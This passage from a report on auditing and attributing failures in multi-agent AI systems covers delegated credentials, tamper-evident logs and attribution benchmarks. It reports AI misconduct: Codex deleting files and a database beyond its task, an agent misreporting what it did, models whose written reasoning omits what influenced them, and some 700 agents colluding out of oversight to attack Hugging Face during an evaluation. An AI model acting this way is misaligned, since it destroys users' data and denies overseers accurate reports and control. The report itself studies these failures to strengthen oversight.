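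This result seems to conflict with MasDrift, where carried permissions performed poorly. A likely explanation is that the employee's permissions were fixed and passed through only one hand-off, whereas in MasDrift a model could add restrictions at every step. Carrying permissions may work if no model rewrites them between steps, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

Delegated credentials make such information hard to forge. A credential of this kind is a digitally signed record that a service can verify before it acts. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has had an extension called token exchange since 2020. An agent presents a credential for the user, and it can add one for itself. A trusted server then issues a new credential that can name both. For the laptop deposit, it might contain these entries:

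| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Person represented | Manager |
| Agent now acting | Payment agent |
| Agents that acted earlier | Sourcing agent, coordinator |
| Permitted action | Pay this supplier |
| Service that may accept it | The company's payment system |
| Expiry | 10:35 |

Under the standard, the list of earlier agents is optional and for information only. The payment system must base its decision on the person represented, the agent now acting and the other main entries. A company that wanted to refuse any payment arranged by an unapproved broker would need an additional rule.

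Researchers are adapting these ideas to AI agents. Xu and colleagues based the way their carried permission passes between agents on the scoped delegation that Tobin South and colleagues described in a 2025 position paper. They also cite the Agent Identity Protocol, a 2026 proposal for verifiable delegation across A2A and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools).

A valid credential proves that a trusted server issued it to the named parties and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the coordinator passed on the manager's limits or that the manager still wants the laptops. At 10:30, the payment agent could have presented a valid credential for the wrong deposit, unless the credential included the goal version and the payment system checked it. Credentials also often grant broad permissions. The manager wanted to be asked first, but "Pay this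 supplier" doesn't require that unless someone adds it as a condition.

### The Codex deletions

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost files after giving it far more access than their tasks required. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost every file on his Mac. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, the software engineer Bruno Lemos then lost an entire production database. He had earlier defended the model because he believed the user's settings were to blame.

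Xu and colleagues present Shumer's case as an example of authority getting lost between agents. In their account, the user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI gave a different explanation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company found a handful of cases, all involving an agent with full access and no sandbox to restrict what it could reach. It said the model tried to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the real directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and said it should not happen even with full access.

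OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a limit lost in a hand-off, so the deletions are weak evidence for that problem. They are better evidence of the need for technical limits that don't depend on an agent's understanding. The request was to clean up one folder, but the agent was able to delete files outside it. A sandbox confined to that folder would have protected the rest of the user's files, whether the agent had lost an instruction or mishandled a setting.

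The model's documentation had also warned that the model could take destructive actions instead of asking the user. OpenAI says instructions to be especially persistent make this more likely. The workers in MasDrift's hierarchies had a somewhat similar instruction to finish their assignments, which is another reason to be cautious about blaming the hierarchy alone for their unauthorised actions.

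OpenAI responded by directing users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. The laptop company could similarly give the payment agent an account that requires the manager's approval for large payments. Then, even if the agent missed the instruction to ask first, it could not send the €30,000 on its own.

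## Recording every decision so that it can be audited

Xu and colleagues explain the Codex deletion differently from OpenAI, and an outsider would need a record of the run to choose between the two explanations. Similarly, after the laptop company lost its €30,000, the manager could ask all three agents what happened, but the company couldn't check their answers without records.

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed its policies and who was responsible if it didn't. This report uses the word more broadly, so an agent can owe an explanation even when nobody can check it, though such an explanation has little value.

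The records should cover every decision node, meaning any point where an agent chooses an action that affects other agents or the outside world. The deposit at 10:30 is an obvious example. The sourcing agent's handling of the goal change at 10:21 also counts, even though the harm came from a message it didn't send.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as:

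V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict on whether the action complied with a policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the protection on the record. Each element depends on a separate condition, and if any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions (s) | What happened? | Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present for those actions |
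| Coverage of the whole run (c) | In what context? | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Checkable policies (ν) | Did the action comply? | Decidability rate: share of policies that the auditor can decide. Detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Attributable responsibility (r) | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain back to the principal. Chain depth: average length of the recovered chains |
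| Trustworthy evidence (σ) | Can the auditor rely on the record? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the record |

The relevant actions include tool calls, payments, approvals and hand-offs. A log's coverage and fidelity can differ widely. For example, a log that records only "payment tool used" each time an agent pays covers every payment, but doesn't show who received the money or how much was paid.

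Even complete entries for individual actions can mislead an auditor who doesn't know what happened between them. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or was working around the policy. The two measures of coverage give an auditor different information about such gaps, because a record with 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

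A missing phase is hard to identify afterwards, as the absent message to the payment agent showed. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase may help. At 10:21 the sourcing agent's software could have opened a phase called "notify agents of goal change". If the log then had an opening marker but no closing one, an auditor would know that the agent had received the change but never finished dealing with it.

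### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

Nian and colleagues limit their measures to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". A check has three possible results: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to decide (written ⊥).

The laptop company might adopt the policy "no payment on a superseded goal". A payment at time t complies if:

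v_used = v(t)

where v_used is the goal version the payment agent acted on, and v(t) is the version in force. At 10:30, v_used was 1 and v(t) was 2, so the payment violated the policy. At 10:15 both would have been 1, and the same payment would have complied. If the records don't contain v_used, the result is ⊥ in both cases.

Nian and colleagues prove that a program can decide a policy only if the relevant records, taken together, contain every field the policy requires. If a required field is missing from all of them, more logging won't help unless it adds that field. Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, but it matters in practice because designers determine which questions an auditor can answer when they choose the fields, before any agent starts work.

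An investigator might still guess that the payment was for version 1, because it went towards a model that the manager had dropped. But if version 2 had changed only the delivery date, the payment would have looked the same under both versions.

Suppose the company has four policies: stay within €150,000, pay only approved suppliers, get the manager's approval for non-refundable payments, and never pay on a superseded goal. Without the version field, an auditor can determine whether the payment complied with at most three of them, so the decidability rate is at most 0.75. Record fidelity could still be perfect, because the supplier, amount and time are enough to reconstruct the payment's external effect. A company that measured only how much detail it logged would miss this problem.

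When the log arrives also matters. If the payment agent's log includes the version but doesn't reach the company until noon, the detection latency is 90 minutes. An auditor could establish the violation, but much too late to stop the payment.

### When the missing chain is the one that matters

Attribution completeness is calculated as:

AC = relevant actions with a full chain ÷ all relevant actions

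The table applies this to five actions in the laptop order. Each chain runs from whoever acted back to the manager.

| Time | Action | Full chain | Chain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Coordinator delegates the purchase | Coordinator, manager | Full |
| Shortly after 10:00 | Sourcing agent delegates the payment | Sourcing agent, coordinator, manager | Full |
| 10:20 | Manager changes the order | Manager | Full |
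| 10:21 | Coordinator passes on the change | Coordinator, manager | Full |
| 10:30 | Payment agent pays €30,000 | Payment agent, sourcing agent, coordinator, manager | Payment agent only |

Four of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness (AC) is 4/5 = 0.8. The average recovered chain has 1.8 members, compared with 2.4 if all the chains were complete. Neither figure accounts for money lost. The only action that cost the company money is the one without a full chain, so AC weighted by euros would be zero.

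Nian and colleagues let each organisation set its own thresholds and give no guidance on suitable values. A company that required an AC of at least 0.8 would accept this record. It should instead require a complete chain for every irreversible action and use the average only for other actions.

The auditor may not be able to repair the missing chain just from the record that the sourcing agent delegated a payment. Suppose the payment agent had also agreed to pay a €30,000 deposit to the same supplier for some monitors. If its log lists only the payee, amount and time, the auditor can't tell which payment belongs to which order.

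Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if nothing in the logged events identifies the hand-off behind an action, at least two different assignments of actions to hand-offs fit the same log. Their six-action example doesn't illustrate this, because sorting the actions by tool or by trace (a linked series of software calls) gives the same two groups. The proof doesn't depend on the example, although its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumption.

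The assumption is realistic for ordinary logs. According to Mishra and Sharad, standard audit logs record who acted but not under which delegation. Tracing tools can carry a delegation identifier but don't define how to use it. A task number isn't enough either, because retries and separate systems can split one hand-off into several sessions. A single number also doesn't show that one hand-off came from another. The system should therefore attach two identifiers when the agent acts, one for the current hand-off and one for the hand-off that led to it.

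An experiment on security failures suggests that linking records across agents can greatly improve attribution. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, compared attribution from each protocol's own logs with attribution from evidence that connected events across agents. The F1 score for identifying the problem agent, which falls when an audit misses a culprit or accuses the wrong agent, was 29.7% with the separate logs and 95.5% with the connected evidence. However, the experimenters had set up one participant in each harmful run to cause the deviation. In the laptop order, several honest agents contributed to the loss, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

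Many organisations may lack even the basic links between agents' actions and the people responsible for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

### Is attribution impossible without a recording protocol?

Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that attribution is "structurally impossible" in a delegation chain of any size unless agents record their delegations under a shared protocol. Even with such a protocol, he says, attribution becomes harder as the chain gets deeper and branches more.

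He reaches this conclusion by comparing the evidence that different systems produce without extra recording tools. Of six kinds of evidence, a fixed-rule system fully produces five, while a multi-agent system built on language models fully produces none. Its agents keep separate logs with no shared identifier, and the text that led to an action may disappear when the task ends.

Solozobov presents the claim as an expectation based on his framework, not as a tested result. The claim seems too strong for a chain as short as the laptop order. The bank statement, the manager's messages and the logs of three agents might be enough to work out what happened, especially if the payment agent had no other jobs. The argument is more convincing as a warning against relying on whatever evidence happens to survive. Nobody can guarantee in advance that this evidence will point to one explanation, and Mishra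 and Sharad prove that it sometimes can't.

### Protecting the record from changes

An auditor also has to know whether anyone altered the record. Nian and colleagues define four levels of integrity. The last column covers the case where someone later changes "version 1" to "version 2" in the entry for the deposit.

| Level | Protection | Effect on the altered entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can edit entries | The change leaves no sign |
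| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering | The auditor has no cryptographic proof that the content is original |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before it | The change breaks the link to later entries |
| 3: signed | Entries or batches carry a digital signature | An outside auditor can detect the change without relying on the company's system |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of entry i can be written as:

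hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. Editing the deposit entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the value used in the next one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

The protection has to start when the system writes the entry. If the company signs its logs at noon, the signature can't show that nobody edited them between 10:30 and noon. A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If the payment agent recorded the wrong version at 10:30, a level 3 record would preserve the error.

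### A model entry for the deposit

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a record format for agents that use tools and delegate work. Each action carries an attribution tuple, a fixed list of fields identifying who stood behind it:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

P lists the members of the delegation chain. The record identifies the planner, which selected the action, and the executor, which made the tool call, so an auditor can tell which agent chose a payment and which agent sent it. The remaining fields are the tool, the authority that all members of the chain share, and the rules the system checked, with the result of each check.

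The table shows what a complete entry for the original payment would contain. It adds the goal version, which the tuple has no field for, along with the history of the change, the hand-off identifiers and the protection on the entry.

| Field | Entry for the deposit |
|---|---|
| Time and action | 10:30, paid a €30,000 non-refundable deposit to the supplier |
| P | Manager, coordinator, sourcing agent, payment agent |
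| Planner | Sourcing agent |
| Executor | Payment agent |
| Tool | Company payment system |
| Authority | Pay this supplier up to €30,000 |
| Rules checked | Spending limit: passed. Approved supplier: passed. Current goal version: not checked |
| Hand-off | Sourcing agent to payment agent, under coordinator to sourcing agent |
| Goal version acted on | 1 |
| Goal version in force | 2 |
| Who changed the goal | Manager, at 10:20 |
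| Change acknowledged | Coordinator at 10:20, sourcing agent at 10:21, payment agent never |
| Integrity | Fingerprint of the previous entry and a digital signature |

The payment agent couldn't have written this entry alone. It had no information about version 2, so it could supply only the version it acted on. The system that stores the order would have to supply the version in force and the history of the change. Fields added after the payment serve only as evidence, but if the company makes the payment system fetch them before it releases any money, the lookup can also serve as the version check that prevents the loss.

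Another entry, for the sourcing agent at 10:21, should show that the agent received version 2 but did not notify the payment agent, which still had a duty under version 1. Without this entry, the auditor could see that the payment agent never acknowledged the change but would have to infer where the message stopped.

The entries should form a tree that follows the hand-offs. Besanson warns against "attribution dilution", in which each action has an author but its connection to the original principal becomes obscure after several hand-offs. This would happen if the coordinator replaced the lower entries with the summary "deposit paid". The summary is accurate but omits which agent requested the payment and which version it was working from.

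### What recording costs and what recovery can add

Nian and colleagues support their case with three kinds of evidence, all from tools that members of their own group built. A security scanner reported 617 problems, 269 of them critical, in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. Almost two-thirds involved tools that accepted input from a language model without validating it.

These findings concern security, but they also matter for auditability, because a record is less trustworthy if an attacker can manipulate the tools it describes. The 617 findings are better read as a sign of weak defaults than as a count of confirmed faults, because the scanner may produce many false alarms. When the group ran a later version on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, the scanner reported 680 problems, and an automatic review dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

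A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of the delays were no longer than 14.7 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

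But Aegis records the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation. For the laptop deposit, it would record the payment agent but might miss the sourcing agent and the coordinator. The 8.3 milliseconds therefore covers only an incomplete record. A complete record would also require communication between systems, which the experiment didn't measure.

Their third tool tries to work out from the text itself which agent wrote it when that record is missing. It subtly adjusts each agent's choice of words as the agent writes, leaving a statistical signal that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

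This result only slightly weakens Solozobov's claim that attribution fails completely without a recording protocol. Somebody has to install the signal before the agents start work, just as they would a recording protocol. The signal also needs text to carry it, and a bank transfer contains only an account number and an amount. No analysis can restore a goal version that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

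The three experiments test separate parts of the problem. Nian and colleagues haven't fully audited any single deployed system, and they didn't study commercial products. Their work shows that creating useful records can take few resources, but not that a company could use those records to settle a real dispute.

### Should agents record every decision?

A busy chain might produce millions of entries, far more than anyone could read. Most of the checking doesn't need a person, however. Besanson has written a program that compares a record with the declared rules. It checks four things:

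1. The system evaluated every rule that applied to the action.
2. It did so at a suitable point, which for a strict prohibition means before or during the action.
3. It gave the required response when a rule was broken.
4. The chain of principals and agents had authority for the action.

A program checks each recorded action against each rule, so five actions and four rules need at most 20 comparisons. A million actions and 50 rules need at most 50 million, which a computer can still manage. The program doesn't need access to the language model or its prompts. People then examine only the discrepancies, although they need to do further work to decide which recorded steps caused a failure.

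The program can't review actions that left no entry, so the company should also compare its records with independent evidence such as bank statements. It also can't apply rules that require judgement, such as "don't reveal information that could identify a customer", which is much harder to check than "don't pay more than €150,000". Besanson has so far used the program only on records from a simulated procurement task.

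Privacy is a harder objection, because detailed records can expose customers' data and employees' conversations to anyone who reads the log. Much of that content isn't needed to establish responsibility. Mishra and Sharad's design classifies actions with four basic verbs (read, write, share and invoke) and records the resource, the agent and the hand-off, but not prompts or the contents of documents. The laptop company needs the goal version and the amount of the deposit, but not the rest of the manager's conversation with the coordinator.

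If an agent shares a customer file and the record leaves out its content, an auditor may not be able to tell which personal details the recipient saw. Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashes in place of full text, but say they haven't established which of these methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. They also acknowledge that keeping records conflicts with data-protection rules that require organisations to collect as little data as possible. A sensible compromise is to keep full entries for irreversible actions and short ones for routine searches, subject to any legal duty to keep more. The company should also restrict who can read the entries and delete them when it no longer needs them. It would still be accepting some loss of privacy so that it can investigate.

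The reasons an agent records may not be the ones that led to its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints to test questions and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Solozobov similarly warns that a model may cite a rule that did not influence its decision. Agents can also be wrong about plain facts, as in the MasDrift run where the lead agent wrongly told the user that nothing had gone to the school.

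Stated reasons therefore need to be checked. Solozobov wants each one supported by evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as the result of a rule check run by ordinary code. Suppose the sourcing agent says at noon that it didn't pass on version 2 because it thought the deposit had already gone out. The record can show whether it received a payment confirmation before 10:30 or asked the payment agent for one. If it did neither, the explanation has no support.

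A good record lets the company establish that the sourcing agent had version 2 at 10:21, had delegated the payment, and sent no warning, though it may not reveal why the agent stayed silent. Those facts are enough to judge many breaches of duty, but not those that depend on intent. Asking the agent to write longer explanations won't establish its intent.

The last objection is that a company can't force other firms to share their agents' logs. Solozobov accepts that his proposed protocol works only if every agent in the chain can take part. An outside supplier may refuse because its logs contain trade secrets, or because its own provider doesn't reveal how the model works. According to Nian and colleagues, joint audits are still an unsolved problem when each party holds only part of the evidence.

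The company can still record the messages that pass between the two firms. Besanson describes a gateway that handles all messages to and from outside agents and labels incoming material with its source. If the payment agent belonged to another firm, the gateway could keep the instruction for version 1, the time it was sent, and a signed receipt. As long as every message had to use the gateway, its record could also show that the company sent no notice of version 2 before 10:30. The company could then trace the missing notice to its own side without access to the other firm's logs.

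Boundary records are less useful when the fault occurs inside the other firm. If the notice reached that firm at 10:25 and the payment went out anyway, the company could prove that the notice arrived but not which of the firm's agents ignored it. The company may not need to know if the firm has agreed to answer for the whole service. The hand-off should state which records each firm will keep and disclose after a loss. If the other firm won't agree to this, the company can let that firm's agent prepare the payment but keep the final release in its own system, where it can check and record the goal version itself.

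## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

A complete record of the laptop order would show which version each agent had at 10:30. To find the cause of the €30,000 loss, a reviewer would still have to work through the entries and decide which ones mattered. Researchers call this failure attribution.

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts traced the causes of failures by hand. For every step in a failed run, each expert marked whether the step had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. Because this is slow, researchers also test whether language models can do it.

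Most of these tests ask for only two answers, the decisive step and the responsible agent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a common definition. Take a failed run, replace one action with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and let the run continue. If the task now succeeds, that action was a decisive error. The decisive step is the earliest such error:

t* = min{t : correcting the action at step t turns the failure into a success}

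The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the checker is responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then.

The two definitions can identify different agents in the laptop order, even if both reviewers judge it by version 2. Under the first definition, the sourcing agent is responsible, because the deposit would have been saved if it hadn't stayed silent at 10:21. But the loss wasn't yet inevitable then, since a warning at 10:29 might still have stopped the payment. Under the second definition, the decisive step is therefore the payment at 10:30, and the payment agent is responsible, although nobody had asked it to check the version.

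### Who&When and its three methods

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, released in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled each failure with one agent and one step. The best result was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The experiments compared three ways of giving a log to a language model:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and then names an agent and a step. It can compare the agents' roles, which helps it name the agent, but it has to find a single entry in a long text.
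- Step by step: the model reads one entry at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. It can't see what comes later, so it may stop at a harmless slip or pass over a decision that causes trouble much further on.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one entry remains. If it chooses the wrong half once, it can no longer reach the right entry.

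Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent that caused the failure, while reading it step by step worked best for identifying the step. None of the three methods would work easily on the laptop order. At 10:21, a step-by-step reader would see the coordinator send a correct message and would then move on, because the sourcing agent's silence leaves no log entry.

Later methods raised these scores. *AgenTracer* trained a small model to trace failures, and it outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Jin and colleagues used the internal signals of a language model as it reads a log. Their method named the right step more often than the strongest alternative, by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

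### Scores in late 2026

Who&When's logs contain agents' outputs but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. In April 2026 they introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and the messages it received.

The most accurate method overall used an agent to search the run's record for likely causes and then restart the run from doubtful steps. The table shows how often this method was right, first with access to the correct answer to the original task and then without it.

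| System that failed | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (several agents, chosen for each task) | 68.2% / 61.2% | 32.9% / 25.9% |
| Magentic-One (several agents with fixed roles) | 68.1% / 61.5% | 33.0% / 27.5% |
| SWE-Agent (a single agent) | 63.6% / 59.1% | 34.1% / 29.6% |

In the single-agent tests, the "right agent" means the right component, such as planning or tool use. The single-agent and multi-agent results are close, so the number of agents seems to matter less than whether the task is to find the agent or the step. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

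With complete records and the same search method but no reruns, accuracy was 66% for agents and 30% for steps. It fell to 54% and 17% when Chen and colleagues hid everything except the agents' outputs. The failure in the laptop order would also be harder to trace from outputs alone, because only the payment agent's inputs would show that it never received version 2.

Mistakes made early in a run can be especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when that step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. A missed goal change could stay hidden in the same way.

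*Who&When Pro*, the largest of the new benchmarks, replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the step that went wrong is known without asking an expert. This produced 12,326 failures involving text, images and video.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three general models on 311 of these failures, all from ALFAgent, a single agent that plays text-based games. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores are much higher than those on TraceElephant, but they aren't evidence that the models have improved at the task, because the errors are artificial and come from one system.

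The benchmark scores agents separately, and only on runs with more than one agent. Under this rule, *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method, had to leave out three systems and kept 89 of its 300 sampled runs. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a small model together with the software around it. At identifying the agent responsible, it beat Qwen3.8-Max by 4.40 points on Who&When Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.16 points on TraceElephant. A company that wants to automate reviews may therefore do better with a small specialised system than with a large general model.

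### High scores without reading the run

A reviewer who always blamed the last step would name the payment agent for the laptop loss without opening the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that blaming the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time in their tests.

The rule of always choosing the last step works because of how the labels are made. Naagarajan and Streif generated failures in simulated airline and retail customer service, then checked each run for an action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, so by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is near the end. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did about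 as well as chance.

They propose reporting how much a method gains over such a rule:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

Each candidate rule always chooses the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. To keep the comparison fair, the best rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half. If always choosing the last step is right 67% of the time, a method with 70% accuracy has an L of only 3 points.

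Naagarajan and Streif applied this correction to 14 sets of results from five benchmarks. The methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage elsewhere, so the correction doesn't show that models are only guessing. The best rule also differs between benchmarks. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. In the ALFAgent runs, a rule that chose the last or second-to-last step was right in only 2 of 311 attempts.

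Another weakness of ALFAgent's runs is that the agent's written reasoning stops at the injected error in 310 of the 311, because the resumed part contains none. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. Adding ordinary reasoning after the error lowered the trained models' scores by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had lower scores originally but lost no more than 9 points, so their scores were better evidence that they had examined the error itself.

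Errors injected on purpose may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, GPT-4.1 and a simple program that used only the words of the current message each found 82 of 163 errors. The program found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Some of this difference may come from the type of task, since all the coding failures had injected errors. Even so, a company shouldn't choose a reviewer for honest mistakes, such as the missed update in the laptop order, based only on how well it finds injected errors.

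Some scoring measures can reward blaming everyone. Xu and Gao also examined Aegis, a benchmark unrelated to the recording program of the same name, in which the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, accusing every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When the answer had to match the faulty agents exactly, accusing every agent was correct 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was correct 20.7% of the time. Only the exact measure is acceptable for deciding who must answer for a loss, because the partial-credit measure penalizes false accusations too little.

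### Do failures have a single cause?

The experts hired by In and colleagues worked independently on 289 runs, and in up to about 60% of cases they disagreed about which steps had caused the failure. Many of the disagreements arose because the experts had different expectations of a good run. For example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another considered it acceptable to start by writing code.

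Two reviewers of the laptop order could disagree in the same way even if both read the log correctly. One might expect an agent that delegates a payment to recall it when the order changes, and so would mark the lack of a recall after 10:21. The other might expect any agent that spends money to check the order first, and so would mark the payment.

In and colleagues therefore keep all the experts' answers and rank each step by the share of experts who marked it. A step that all three marked should be fixed first. When the researchers sampled several answers from each language model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. The researchers conclude that models did badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer.

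This explains some of the low scores but probably not all of them. Missing information also matters: hiding the agents' inputs in TraceElephant lowered accuracy at identifying the step from 30% to 19% on the same runs and labels. Experts also agree more often on some tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each chose one critical error per run, and at least two of them agreed in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of software runs. Those figures may include runs where the third annotator disagreed. The annotators also had to choose one error, while the experts in the other study could mark as many steps as they liked.

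A failure can also contain several real errors that depend on one another. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that TRAIL, a set of 148 human-annotated runs, contains 841 errors, or nearly six per run. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) gave models a map of which kinds of error tend to lead to others. On one part of TRAIL, the map raised GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying the kinds of error from 25.76% to 37.20%. The model still had trouble locating errors, and its score for getting both the kind and the location right rose only from 4.59% to 9.48%.

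Benchmarks have started to accept more than one answer for the same run. Who&When Pro does this for some runs, according to *DeFA*'s description of the scoring.

### A goal change moves the first wrong step

Every definition of a decisive step depends on what counts as success, and the main benchmarks settle that before the run begins. Jin and colleagues give each run one task and one test of whether it succeeded. TraceElephant stores one task instruction per run, with no place for a later version. A reviewer of the laptop order has at least four standards to choose from, and they lead to different answers:

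| Standard for judging each action | First wrong action | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 throughout | None | None |
| Version 2 throughout | Order for 200 laptops at 10:00 | Coordinator |
| Version in force at the time | Payment at 10:30 | Payment agent |
| Latest version the acting agent had received | None | None |

A benchmark that judged the whole run by the final goal, version 2, would unfairly blame the coordinator for ordering 200 laptops, even though the manager didn't ask for 120 until twenty minutes later. Judging each step by the version in force at the time avoids this, but it blames the payment agent for a change that never reached it.

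The last standard is the fairest to each agent, and no recorded action was wrong under it. The only possible fault is that the sourcing agent didn't send the message, which a model can't identify if it has to choose an entry from the log.

A reviewer can get further by using the last two standards together. Let v(t) be the version in force at time t, as before, and let u(t) be the latest version that the acting agent had received. There are three possibilities:

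1. The action fits v(t). The agent served the current goal.
2. The action conflicts with both v(t) and u(t). The agent departed from the goal it had been given, so the reviewer should examine that agent first.
3. The action fits u(t) but conflicts with v(t). The agent was out of date, so the reviewer should follow the update from the principal down the chain until it stops.

The deposit is an example of the third case, and the update stops at the sourcing agent. The procedure is untested and needs a record of what each agent received and wrote. It finds where the update stopped, but whether the sourcing agent had a duty to pass it on depends on the terms of the hand-off.

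At least one recent study, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), lets the goal develop during the work. Reviewers examined 263 failures using the original request, the later feedback and the agents' actions. They labelled each failure with the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome. One category covers behaviour that the user had already asked for and the agent left out. This is close to judging an agent by the latest version of the request it had received. A similar benchmark for delegation chains would also need cases where the update reached only some agents.

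### The investigation of 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

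That count separates the agents that took part from those that didn't, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed or whether the attack would have gone ahead without it. The agents weren't supposed to be in contact, so a reviewer can't use an assigned delegation chain to work out who was acting for whom. Looking for one responsible agent and one decisive step would make little sense with 700 participants.

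METR tentatively concluded that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than by a wish to steal the answers. Investigators have to infer such a motive from what agents wrote and did, but Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

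## Dividing responsibility when several agents contributed

Under the but-for test, the most common test of causation, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The attack on Hugging Face might well have gone ahead even if any single one of the 700 agents had stayed out, so investigators who applied the test to each agent separately could conclude that none of them caused the attack they carried out together.

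The test works better on the laptop order. Either a warning from the sourcing agent or a version check by the payment agent would have prevented the €30,000 loss, so each omission is a but-for cause, whether or not the agent had a duty to act.

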